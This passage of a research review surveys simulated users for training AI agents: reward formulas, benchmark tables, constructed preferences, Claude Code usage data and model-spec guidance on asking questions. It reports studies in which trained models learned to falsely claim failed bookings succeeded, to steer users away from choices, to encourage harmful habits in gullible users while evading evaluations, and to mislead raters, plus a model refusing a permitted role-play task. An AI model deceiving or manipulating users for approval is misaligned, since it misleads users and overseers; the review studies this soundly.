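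MIMESIS practises these behaviours as a customer talking to a support agent. A judge rates whether the assigned behaviour appears (*e*), whether it comes at a suitable point (*p*), how natural the conversation is (*n*) and whether it fits the facts of the scenario (*c*). The reward is

*r* = (2*e* + 1.5*p* + *n* + 0.5*c*) / 5.

The program halves the reward if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of showing it, for example by writing "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". Early in training, the larger model did this in 41% of conversations. A third of the practice conversations have no assigned awkward behaviour, so that the simulator doesn't become difficult all the time. Fit with the scenario counts for only a tenth of the reward, so a simulator that ignores the scenario's facts could still earn 0.9.

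The resulting simulated user can be too difficult. In one retail task, the customer is a private person who wants a cheaper desk lamp. The real participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. The larger MIMESIS model kept refusing and finally asked for a transfer to someone else. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 were too compliant and gave the details immediately.

### Agents trained with MIMESIS

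Phan and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B in UserRL's environments, one with GPT-5.5 as the user and one with the larger MIMESIS model. They tested both with nine other simulated users: five general-purpose assistant models and four purpose-built simulators. The agent that trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.54 compared with 26.10 for the other agent.

The table gives scores averaged over the nine users, on UserRL's scale multiplied by 100. In the overall score, every test task has equal weight.

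| Environment | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | 6.4 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| TauGym | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| FunctionGym | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 |
| TurtleGym | 18.2 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| PersuadeGym | 39.2 | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| SearchGym (held out) | 32.6 | 46.2 | 49.4 |
| TelepathyGym (held out) | 39.0 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| IntentionGym (held out) | 174.6 | 164.9 | 192.9 |
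| Overall | 18.5 | 26.1 | 29.5 |

FunctionGym and IntentionGym account for nearly two thirds of the overall difference. IntentionGym is the encouraging case, because it tests whether an agent asks about details missing from a request, and neither agent had practised on it. The agent trained with MIMESIS improved at this, while the one trained with GPT-5.5 became slightly worse.

The gain in FunctionGym is harder to interpret because a fixed program plays the user in that UserRL environment. A better simulator cannot have made practice there more realistic. The agent may have picked up useful habits in the other environments, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

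In TravelGym, where the agent has to uncover a traveller's preferences, the new simulator made almost no difference. Both of Phan and colleagues' agents scored far below the 57.3 that Qian and colleagues reported (as 0.573) for a trained 8B agent. The studies used different test users and training procedures, so the reason for the gap isn't clear, but neither agent had become good at this task.

The PersuadeGym scores with Claude Opus 5 as the simulated user are meaningless. Phan and colleagues report that the model refused to play a user whom the agent was trying to persuade, so every agent scored zero.

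MIMESIS's private thoughts allow another kind of training. After each exchange, a coaching model reads the simulated user's thought and next message, then writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent that has seen the note computes how likely it would have been to write each word of the original reply. Words that become more likely get more weight when the agent learns from its own reply, according to

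weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−5*d*)),

where *d* is the logarithm of the word's probability with the note minus the logarithm without it. A word that the note makes twice as likely gets a weight of 0.97, and a word that it makes half as likely gets 0.03. The agent never sees the notes in use.

Coaching raised the overall average to 31.09 and the TravelGym average to 17.4, but lowered the IntentionGym score from 192.9 to 185.0. The coaching notes also depend on the thoughts attributed to a simulated user. If those thoughts differ from real people's, the agent will learn the error in more detail than it could from a single score.

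Phan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the agents only with simulated users, which may share the same biases. This limitation matters because Suh and colleagues found that an assistant can improve by 12 points with an unfamiliar simulator without improving at all with people.

### Varied, difficult and guarded users

Suh and colleagues took their personas from *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), which adds four kinds of difficult behaviour to simulated users while keeping the information an agent needs to complete the task. Adding these behaviours requires only different instructions. In Suh and colleagues' comparison, personas added just 1.1 points to what real openings had achieved, but the experiment used only a handful of personas, each described in a short paragraph.

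*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* automates the search for such descriptions, and Phan and colleagues report that training on the resulting conversations made agents more robust. Both methods still depend on a model following instructions about how to behave, and in another benchmark that Phan and colleagues cite, models tended to exaggerate written traits. An "impatient" user may then be impatient in every message, which teaches the agent little about when a user will lose patience.

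A simulator can instead learn from a reward for passing as human, as Gul and colleagues' does. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) takes its name from the same idea, and Phan and colleagues use that paper's measure, Turing distance. It is the gap between a judge's accuracy in telling real from simulated conversations and the 50% expected by chance. MIMESIS scored 38.7, so the judge was still right about 89% of the time. The best general-purpose model scored 42.3.

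In another approach, used by Deng and colleagues and by UserBench, the simulated user reveals each piece of information only in response to a specific question. This strict rule is predictable, so an agent trained only with such users may keep asking about things that a real user would have volunteered.

### Resembling people and training good assistants

The best training partner in Suh and colleagues' experiment was a fine-tuned simulator, but UserLM, a simulator made in much the same way, scored below GPT-4o on the User-Sim Index. Much of this disagreement comes from the tasks, since both simulators learned from short summaries of a goal, whereas the index uses τ-bench's detailed scripts. Suh and colleagues expect their simulator to struggle in τ-bench for that reason and did not try it there.

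Fine-tuned simulators can score well. On a five-part version of the index, which leaves out the ratings that users give the agent, the trained simulators Osim-8B (80.4) and the larger MIMESIS model (80.2) beat the best general-purpose model, GPT-5.5 (76.7). Other trained simulators scored as low as 61.3. The data and the later stages of training evidently matter as much as the decision to train on human messages.

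Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent completed 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench tasks when three leading assistant models played the user, against a reported 63.6% when people did. Zhou and colleagues obtained the same figure for people with an agent based on GPT-5.2. If the 63.6% comes from Zhou and colleagues' conversations, part of the difference reflects a stronger agent rather than an easier user.

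Gul and colleagues measure the share of simulated conversations that are valid. A conversation is valid if it conveys at least 80% of the details in the user's goal, ends properly, avoids basic faults such as the simulated user slipping into the assistant's role, and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors.

| User | Details conveyed | Pass as human | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
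| GPT-5.6-Sol, told to act as a user | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| Gul and colleagues' simulator | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real people | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

By this standard, about six in seven conversations with Suh and colleagues' simulator are unusable, although training with it produced the better assistant. The problem is worse for more complex goals, as the simulator conveyed 88% of the details when a goal had only one and 40% when it had seven.

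A simulator with these faults can still be a useful training partner because GRPO compares several conversations about the same goal. If the simulated user omits a requirement in all of them, every score falls by a similar amount, so the replies can still be compared. When researchers use a simulator to test an agent, however, the same omission counts as the agent's failure.

That tolerance probably doesn't extend to training an agent to ask questions. If the agent asks the right question but the simulated user has lost track of its goal and gives an irrelevant answer, the agent gets no reward for asking. If this happens often, the agent learns not to ask. Training an agent to elicit preferences therefore requires a simulated user that can be vague or impatient like a person but still keeps track of its goal. Gul and colleagues' simulator comes closer to this, although it too produced valid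 conversations only 13% of the time when the goal had seven details. They evaluated the simulator's conversations, but not assistants trained with it.

Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of resemblance with how well each simulator's assistant did on WildBench. Similarity in meaning, in message length and in when the user stops broadly matched the assistants' ranking, but similarity in word length and capitalisation did not. With so few simulators, these patterns are only suggestive. They are plausible, though, because an assistant can learn more from a dissatisfied user leaving than from a user's missing capital letters.

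## Users without settled preferences, and agents that change them

Nearly all the simulated users described so far start with a fixed list of preferences, but real people often don't. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) reviewed two decades of psychology experiments and concluded that people often form a preference only when they state it or make a choice. These are called constructed preferences.

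One of these experiments took place on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- The safe bet gives an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gives a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Participants first chose one, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% of the time they put a higher price on the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

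Slovic explains that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, whereas people who choose between bets pay more attention to the chance of winning. Someone who acts on both their choice and their prices can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose they hold the long shot and would choose the safe bet over it, but price the safe bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. They will swap the long shot for the safe bet, sell the safe bet for 8 chips, and buy the long shot back for 12, so they end up with the same bet and 4 fewer chips.

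An agent that asks "Which would you pick?" may therefore learn something different from one that asks "What is each worth to you?" A simulated user with a fixed list of preferences would answer both questions consistently.

People can also have tastes they are unable to report. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated responses from 21 models. Their stated priorities were a poor guide to which concrete features led them to rate a response highly. An agent that relied on those stated priorities would have served them poorly, though this doesn't show that they made up their preferences on the spot.

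### CoShop and the non-expert shopper

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) built a simulated user who starts out knowing only some of their preferences. In their example, a first-time buyer of hiking boots can state a size and a budget, but asking what lug depth they want is useless because they have never heard of it. Lug depth is the depth of the tread, which affects what ground the boots can handle.

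The model of the user, CoPref, borrows a distinction from economics and sorts the features of a product into three kinds:

- For a search feature, such as price, the user knows what they want, and a question is enough.
- For an experience feature, the user has to see examples before they can tell what they like.
- For a credence feature, such as the difference between two fabrics, the user needs an explanation first.

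Examples and explanations also work for search features. When the agent mentions a feature in a suitable way, the program adds it to the preferences the user has formed.

The CoShop benchmark uses this model. It has 100 simulated users for each of its clothes, film and book catalogues. Each user's target is the last item that a real customer bought or rated at least 4 out of 5. In five turns of conversation, the agent can ask up to 20 questions and show up to 10 items. It then searches the catalogue on its own and recommends five items. The user picks one based only on the preferences formed so far, and the pair succeeds if that item is the target.

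| Agent | Clothes | Films | Books | Share of preferences formed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42% | 46% | 20% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% | 23% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% | 29% |

No agent exceeded 56% in any catalogue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, compared with 27.6% after a conversation, so searching wasn't the problem, at least for the stronger models. GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, had the best average because its users formed the most preferences.

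Clarifying questions failed partly because users did not yet have answers to many of them. When Saracay and colleagues changed the users so that a question could reveal any preference, GPT-5.2's average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 57.0%. The agents' instructions summarised the theory, yet in a typical conversation the agent asked between 6 and 10 questions and gave no technical explanation. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked the user to confirm something they had already said.

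The researchers propose instead that the agent inform the user before asking, by showing examples, pointing out features the user hasn't considered, and explaining the technical ones. They tested part of this by replacing the agents' descriptions of items with complete ones from the catalogue. With GPT-4.1-mini, the share of preferences formed rose from 44% to 61%, and accuracy from 36% to 46%. However, real shoppers, unlike simulated ones, would stop reading before they had taken in every attribute of an item.

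Some of CoShop's difficulty comes from how it classifies features. The program infers each user's three groups of features from past purchases, and it treats the author's name as a credence feature for all 100 book buyers, though most readers can say whether they have a favourite author without needing an explanation first. Having a single target book is also strict, since a real customer might be just as happy with another of the 39,050 books.

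A small study with people supports the basic idea. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 participants about ten features of a sweater, and every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. But the study counted any written answer as a preference. It therefore can't separate the two kinds of answer that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes: constructed preferences, which rest on considerations the person cares about, and non-attitudes, where a person answers without having a preference.

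### Training agents to help users find out what they want

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a similar simulated user, whose wishes form a tree from vague to specific. For example, one user wants an essay with a "unique tone". More specifically, the tone should be personal but composed, and more specifically still, personally revealing but emotionally restrained. At first the user can express only the vague wish. It can express the next one once the agent asks about it directly or produces a draft that satisfies it. A draft that doesn't satisfy it can also help, because people learn from seeing what they don't want.

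The reward for each reply is

*r* = (wishes newly discovered) − min(λ × (tokens above a limit), 1),

where λ sets the penalty for long replies. In simulated creative-writing tasks, training raised the share of discoverable wishes that Qwen3-8B uncovered from 35.2% to 45.2%. CollabLLM, whose training had mainly taught it to ask clarifying questions, uncovered 37.3%, slightly less than the untrained model it was built from (38.2%).

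The difference was smaller with people. Seventy-five participants each wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. The share who rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10 was 84% for the trained model, 80% for the untrained model, and 72% for the untrained model with a prompt to help users explore. Each group had about 25 people, so the gap between 84% and 80% is one person.

*ACCORD* includes preferences that arise only when the agent mentions something, and these are also hard to satisfy. In its shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 23% of them, compared with 80% of the preferences that a question could reveal.

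All these simulators fix in advance what the user will turn out to want. CoPref takes the preferred values from the target item. Kim and colleagues say they model the discovery of preferences, not their construction, so the assistant can't steer users towards anything new. An agent in these environments therefore gains nothing by trying to change what the user wants, but it also never encounters a user whose preferences it could change. Real people have no fixed tree of preferences, so counting the new wishes they express would reward an agent for wishes it had induced.

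### When "satisfy the user" has two answers

Suppose a traveller is choosing between a walking trip and a beach resort. The agent describes resorts enthusiastically, and the traveller's ratings out of 10 change.

| | Walking trip | Resort |
|---|---|---|
| Before the description | 8 | 3 |
| After the description | 5 | 9 |

If the goal is to satisfy the traveller's original preferences, the agent should keep quiet about resorts and book the walking trip, for a score of 8. If the goal is satisfaction at the end, it should give the speech and book the resort, for a score of 9. The traveller would sincerely report being happy with the resort. Under the second goal, the agent has even more reason to change the traveller's mind if good walking trips are hard to find.

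*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. The usual model of a decision problem scores every action with one reward function. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on θ, the person's current state of mind, and the agent's actions can change θ. The best plan according to one θ may be a bad one according to another, and the model doesn't specify which θ should be used to judge it.

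Their simplest example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He values the first one the agent shows him at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. Showing him none is worth 0. If the agent adds up the value Bob gives each one when he sees it, three conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so the best plan is to convert him.

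Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences prevents this but creates the opposite problem. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the agent learned his preferences, the best plan would be to keep him believing, even if he later started to doubt. Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals and found that each either allows influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the agent may do nothing useful. They also point out that the influence can look good if the same numbers are given a different story, such as one in which Bob dreads exercise until he has tried it.

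Existing training methods involve an unstated choice about which preferences count. An elicitation environment with a fixed list of preferences uses the user's original ones. A satisfaction rating at the end of a conversation, like those in CollabLLM's test with people, uses the final ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that the standard way of training chatbots on human rankings is also closest to using final preferences, because people judge a response after it has affected them.

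### Manipulation learned from simulated feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied the effects of training on final satisfaction in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, the model learned from those with especially good or bad ratings, then held new ones.

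In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the agent can see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It also learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This second tactic is steering, because the agent tried to weaken a preference it couldn't satisfy.

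Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the agent from lying about completed bookings, but the agent steered users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at recognising. Adding standard safety data didn't help much in the tests that used it, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

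In a therapy setting, the researchers made 2% of simulated users gullible and likely to reward encouragement of harmful habits. The trained model encouraged those users' harmful habits but behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change from the original model.

Williams and colleagues wrote weaknesses into the simulated users' instructions and tested no real users. The experiment shows that training a model will uncover such weaknesses if they exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are among real users. The model was small by today's standards, although larger models of the time, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

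Some later and parallel work makes the concern less hypothetical. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which models trained on human raters' approval learned to mislead the raters about whether answers were correct. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, studied how people perceive manipulative design in chatbots, including language that subtly steers users towards particular choices. The newer simulators avoid the problem by scoring the agent on a fixed target instead of the user's approval. This removes the reward for steering during training, but doesn't show how the agent will treat a real person whose wishes can change.

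### PersuadeGym pays for a change of mind

One of UserRL's training environments rewards influence directly. In PersuadeGym, the simulated user starts out strongly agreeing with a claim about technology policy, social issues or government, and the agent has to argue against it. After each message, the language model that plays the user writes a reply and reports its position on a seven-step scale from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree". The reward for a message is

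*r* = (steps moved towards disagreement) / 6,

with nothing deducted if the user moves back. An agent that takes the user from "Strongly Agree" to "Neutral" in one message earns 3/6 = 0.5.

The trained 8-billion-parameter agent scored 0.532, so it moved the user 3.2 steps on average, to just past neutral. The simulated user is told to change its mind only for compelling evidence and to point out fallacies. But nobody checks the agent's facts, so a made-up statistic gets the same reward as a real one if the user believes it. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the user's original opinion was reasonable.

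Arguing a case is a useful skill when someone asks for it, but combining it with preference elicitation creates a risk. Qian and colleagues trained the same agent to change users' minds and to find out what travellers want, using the same channel for sending messages. They didn't test whether the agent became pushier when helping users choose hotels. Williams and colleagues give some reason to check, since the harmful habits their models learned in one setting often appeared in others. However, training doesn't always make agents more persuasive. Neither of the agents that Phan and colleagues later trained in these environments improved at PersuadeGym.

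The simulated user may also be easier to sway than a person. In Naous and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, playing the user, sometimes abandoned its goal when the assistant suggested another topic. If an agent's score depends on what such a user currently says it wants, the agent can score higher by suggesting something easier.

### Where a fixed list is good enough

Many requests do come with settled preferences. Someone who has a meeting at two o'clock, needs a refund or wears size 42 shoes knows this before the conversation starts. Slovic limits the claim that people construct preferences as they choose to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and medical treatments. The preference reversals also disappeared in some later experiments, where people made the same kind of choice repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent.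 Someone who books the same flight every month is in roughly that position.

Kim and colleagues looked for changes of mind in their 75 conversations with people and found a real reversal in only four. This supports the assumption that preferences mostly become more specific over time. It is weaker evidence that the assistant didn't steer people, because someone it steered from the start would have no earlier preference to reverse.

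So a fixed list of preferences seems a fair model for routine bookings and customer service, but a poor one for choosing a first pair of hiking boots or writing a personal essay. For the latter, an agent has to supply information, and any selection of information will influence the result. Slovic, citing the philosopher Douglas MacLean, describes the same difficulty in medicine. A physician who explains the options helps construct the patient's preference and should do so consciously and without dominating, though MacLean had no simple rule for how.

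### Tests for telling informing from steering

Carroll and colleagues offer one formal test, which they call unambiguous desirability. Let π be the agent's way of behaving, π₀ doing nothing, and *EU*_θ the expected value as judged by a person in state of mind θ. The agent passes if

*EU*_θ(π) ≥ *EU*_θ(π₀) for every θ that the person could reach.

Suppose the traveller would have booked the walking trip without help. The speech about resorts fails the test because, by the preferences the traveller arrived with, the result rates 3 instead of 8. Finding the same walking trip for less money passes because the traveller would prefer that both before and after the conversation.

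The words "every θ" matter because a boot buyer with no opinion about lug depth won't object to any choice the agent makes. Comparing only the buyer's preferences before and after would therefore let the agent push any boots. The full test also includes the preferences the buyer might have had after a fairer explanation. But with so many possible preferences to satisfy, often no action passes except doing nothing. The test would also forbid an agent from correcting a mistake if the person, while still mistaken, would have preferred to be left alone.

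Other tests are less complete but easier to run. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that models shouldn't learn from variation that depends on wording or the order of options. Researchers could give two groups the same facts in different orders and see whether the groups end up wanting different things. If they do, the presentation is determining their preferences.

Another test would change what is convenient for the agent while keeping the user's situation the same. In the booking task, an honest warning about the weather in New York should appear equally often whether the booking tool works or not. If it appears mainly when the tool fails, the agent is steering the user toward what is convenient for the agent.

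An agent's design can also reduce its influence on users' preferences. *DimSteer* (2026) finds ways a piece of writing could vary, such as how warm or direct it is, and shows them to the writer as controls. The writer may discover a preference they had never put into words, but they choose the direction themselves. The system still has some influence because it decides which controls to show.

Researchers can run the test with the broken booking tool on simulated users, because it examines what the agent says. The other two tests depend on how a person's wishes respond to information, and a simulated user's design or training data determines how its wishes respond. Those tests need real participants, ideally with a record of what they wanted beforehand and a second interview some time later. People who have just answered an agent's questions also tend to check its work less carefully, so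 asking them immediately whether it steered them is unlikely to be enough.

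## What deployed assistants show

People who use an assistant for their own work bring their own tasks and preferences, whereas in experiments researchers choose the task and often the preferences too. Developers hold records of millions of conversations from such everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses these records to measure how often Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops to consult the user and how often the user interrupts it.

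### How often Claude Code stops to ask

In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often as tasks got harder, but their interruptions increased more slowly. The researchers couldn't read the conversations because of privacy rules, so Claude itself classified them. The table shows the most common reasons it found.

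| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical background | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
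| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only two of Claude's reasons for stopping, offering a choice between approaches and asking about a vague request, are mainly about what the user wants. Together they account for 48% of the total. Claude offered a choice nearly three times as often as it asked about a vague request. Offering choices may suit people without settled preferences.

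In nearly a third of the interruptions, users gave Claude something it lacked, and Claude might have prevented some of these by asking a question earlier. But users interrupt only when they notice a problem. If the agent breaks a constraint the user never mentioned and returns a finished task, the session may look smooth in the records.

The records also can't show whether the questions helped. Because Claude asks more on hard tasks, sessions with questions could go worse on average than sessions without them, even if asking always improved the chance of success. Suppose an agent has 800 simple sessions and 200 complex ones, and asks a question in 10% of the simple sessions and 50% of the complex ones. Then 100 of the 180 sessions with questions are complex, compared with 100 of the 820 sessions without.

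| Sessions | Success without a question | Success with a question |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90% of 720 | 95% of 80 |
| Complex | 40% of 100 | 60% of 100 |
| All | 84% of 820 | 76% of 180 |

Asking a question helps in both simple and complex sessions, yet sessions with a question succeed less often overall, because agents ask more in complex sessions and those fail more often. Comparing sessions of similar complexity would remove this distortion. But agents also ask more when a request is unclear, and this is hard to adjust for because the records rarely include what the user really wanted. A developer could avoid the problem by running an experiment that suppresses some of the agent's questions at random.

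Users also change with practice. New users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people learning to watch the agent and step in when needed. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who disliked the agent may have stopped using it before becoming experienced. Whatever the cause, a simulated user who behaves the same way in every session can't teach an agent to adjust to this change.

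Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything, may affect how often it asks.

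### When developers want a model to ask

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, tells the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question (OpenAI, 2025). This is an informal version of the value of information from decision theory. The model should first look for the answer in the conversation, in files or on the web. It should then attempt the task and mention what information would improve the result, unless a mistake would have serious consequences or the task is too ambiguous.

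OpenAI gave examples of when a model should ask a clarifying question and when it should just answer. If someone wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should ask about tone and memories, because a generic card would be of little use. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, it should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to cover a different Rochester. If someone asks for the Giants' roster, it should ask which Giants they mean or cover them all, unless its memory shows which team they support.

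OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The new version rejects literal obedience but warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* illustrates its new section on memory and context with several of OpenAI's examples. A user who has already discussed their three restaurants should get a marketing plan for them without naming them again. If a user once told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and now asks for a chocolate cake, the model should ask one question. If the same user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should just order them.

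Remembered facts can also be a reason to ask. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants pad thai from somewhere nearby, and an old order email mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should choose a restaurant and then, before ordering, ask the user whether to add a note about the allergy. OpenAI considers it wrong either to ignore the allergy or to tell the restaurant about it without asking. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the principle but finds the example odd, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases.

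Sometimes the model can use what it remembers without asking a question. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may consider that the person once said they wanted predictable hours, as long as it makes this assumption visible and lets them correct it.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic likewise wants the model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and to avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. Anthropic distinguishes the immediate request from the user's final goals and from background standards that the user might not mention even if asked about those goals. For example, someone who wants a bug fixed probably wants the program to stay in the same language. A general question is unlikely to reveal this, so the agent has to infer it.

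OpenAI's advice to developers leans further towards acting first. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI warns in its November 2026 guide that the model may propose a step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI suggests prompting it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should stop if it is blocked, the scope of the task changes a lot, or the user has to make a decision, and it should check before doing anything destructive.

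These documents describe how the companies want their assistants to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully follow the updated Model Spec. The rules also differ from what most elicitation environments teach. In UserBench, for instance, the simulated user reveals preferences mainly in reply to specific questions, so an agent that practises there has little chance to learn when stating an assumption would work as well as asking a question.

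### The case for acting first

A capable task executor may serve people better than an agent that keeps consulting them. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) point out that on long tasks each question can halt the work, add delay and force a supervisor to switch attention. They remove information from fully specified tasks, then run agents on them to see whether the missing information matters. Some omissions are benign, and asking about those interrupts the work without helping.

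When an assistant stops to ask a question, the delay is longer if the user has left. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a question will often reach someone who is watching. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier. A user who leaves such a task running and returns to find that it stopped for a question in the second minute has lost most of that time. In its guide for GPT-6.2, OpenAI suggests a partial remedy, which is to give the model a tool for asking a question while it continues with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

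An agent may also be able to find the answer itself, in which case asking wastes the user's time. A programmer's existing files show which language and style they use, and a calendar may show a two o'clock meeting that rules out a flight with a long layover.

People can also discover a preference faster by reading a draft than by answering a question. Someone who can't say what tone they want in a letter may know at once that a draft is too formal. In Tix's study, the advantage of asking questions first shrank once people could revise the documents.

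Whether to draft or ask depends partly on how easily the user can spot a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the first draft is right and *d* the time the user spends getting a wrong draft corrected. If the user notices every mistake, drafting first leads to an average correction time of (1 − *p*) × *d*. Suppose *p* is 0.8, a correction takes 3 minutes, and answering a question takes 1 minute and always leads to the right result. The average correction time is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 minutes, so drafting first takes less of the user's time than asking.

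Now suppose the user notices only 60% of mistakes, and that each unnoticed one eventually costs 20 minutes. Drafting costs

0.2 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 20) = 1.96 minutes,

and asking is better. The 60% is not especially pessimistic. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered no questions accepted 39% of the faulty recommendations.

Acting first therefore makes sense for the tone of a letter, which the user can judge immediately, but less so for a cancellation policy buried in a booking. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. This favours acting first, although someone still has to notice a mistake before it can be reversed.

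### Can memory replace questions?

An assistant that remembers its users could ask fewer questions over time. A later Anthropic study reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which would give such an assistant plenty to learn from. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this kind of memory helps by giving agents repeated sessions with the same simulated users.

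Each of the 100 users has three preferences about how the agent should communicate, such as putting the key points at the end of a reply. Each user works through 20 problems from each of five sets, covering mathematics, logic, general knowledge and medicine, with one problem per session. The user keeps a draft answer, which the agent can't see, and updates it only when a reply is helpful and follows the user's preferences. If a reply violates a preference, the user tells the agent. At the end of each session, the agent writes notes on what it learned about the user and can consult them in later sessions.

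The agent learns the user's preferences mostly from corrections, without having to ask. Mehri and colleagues measured how many of the final draft answers were right and how often the user had to enforce a preference. They also trained two of the models to write better notes. A judge compared the notes with the messages in which the user had enforced a preference, and rewarded notes that included all of those preferences and no invented ones.

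| Agent | Correct answers: no memory | With memory | With trained note-taking | Corrections per session: no memory | With memory | With trained note-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.2% | 35.2% | 39.6% | 2.67 | 2.62 | 2.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 35.5% | 36.8% | 2.63 | 2.11 | 1.85 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% | 45.5% | – | 3.00 | 2.65 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.8% | 46.4% | – | 2.98 | 1.96 | – |

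Memory reduced the number of corrections for every model, and training reduced it further. For Llama-3.3-70B, the burden on the user fell fastest in the first five sessions. Even the best agent still needed almost two corrections per session on average, though each user had only three preferences. Agents that received the exact list of preferences from the start did about as well as those that built up their own notes, and sometimes worse, so agents must have had trouble following preferences they knew, as well as remembering them.

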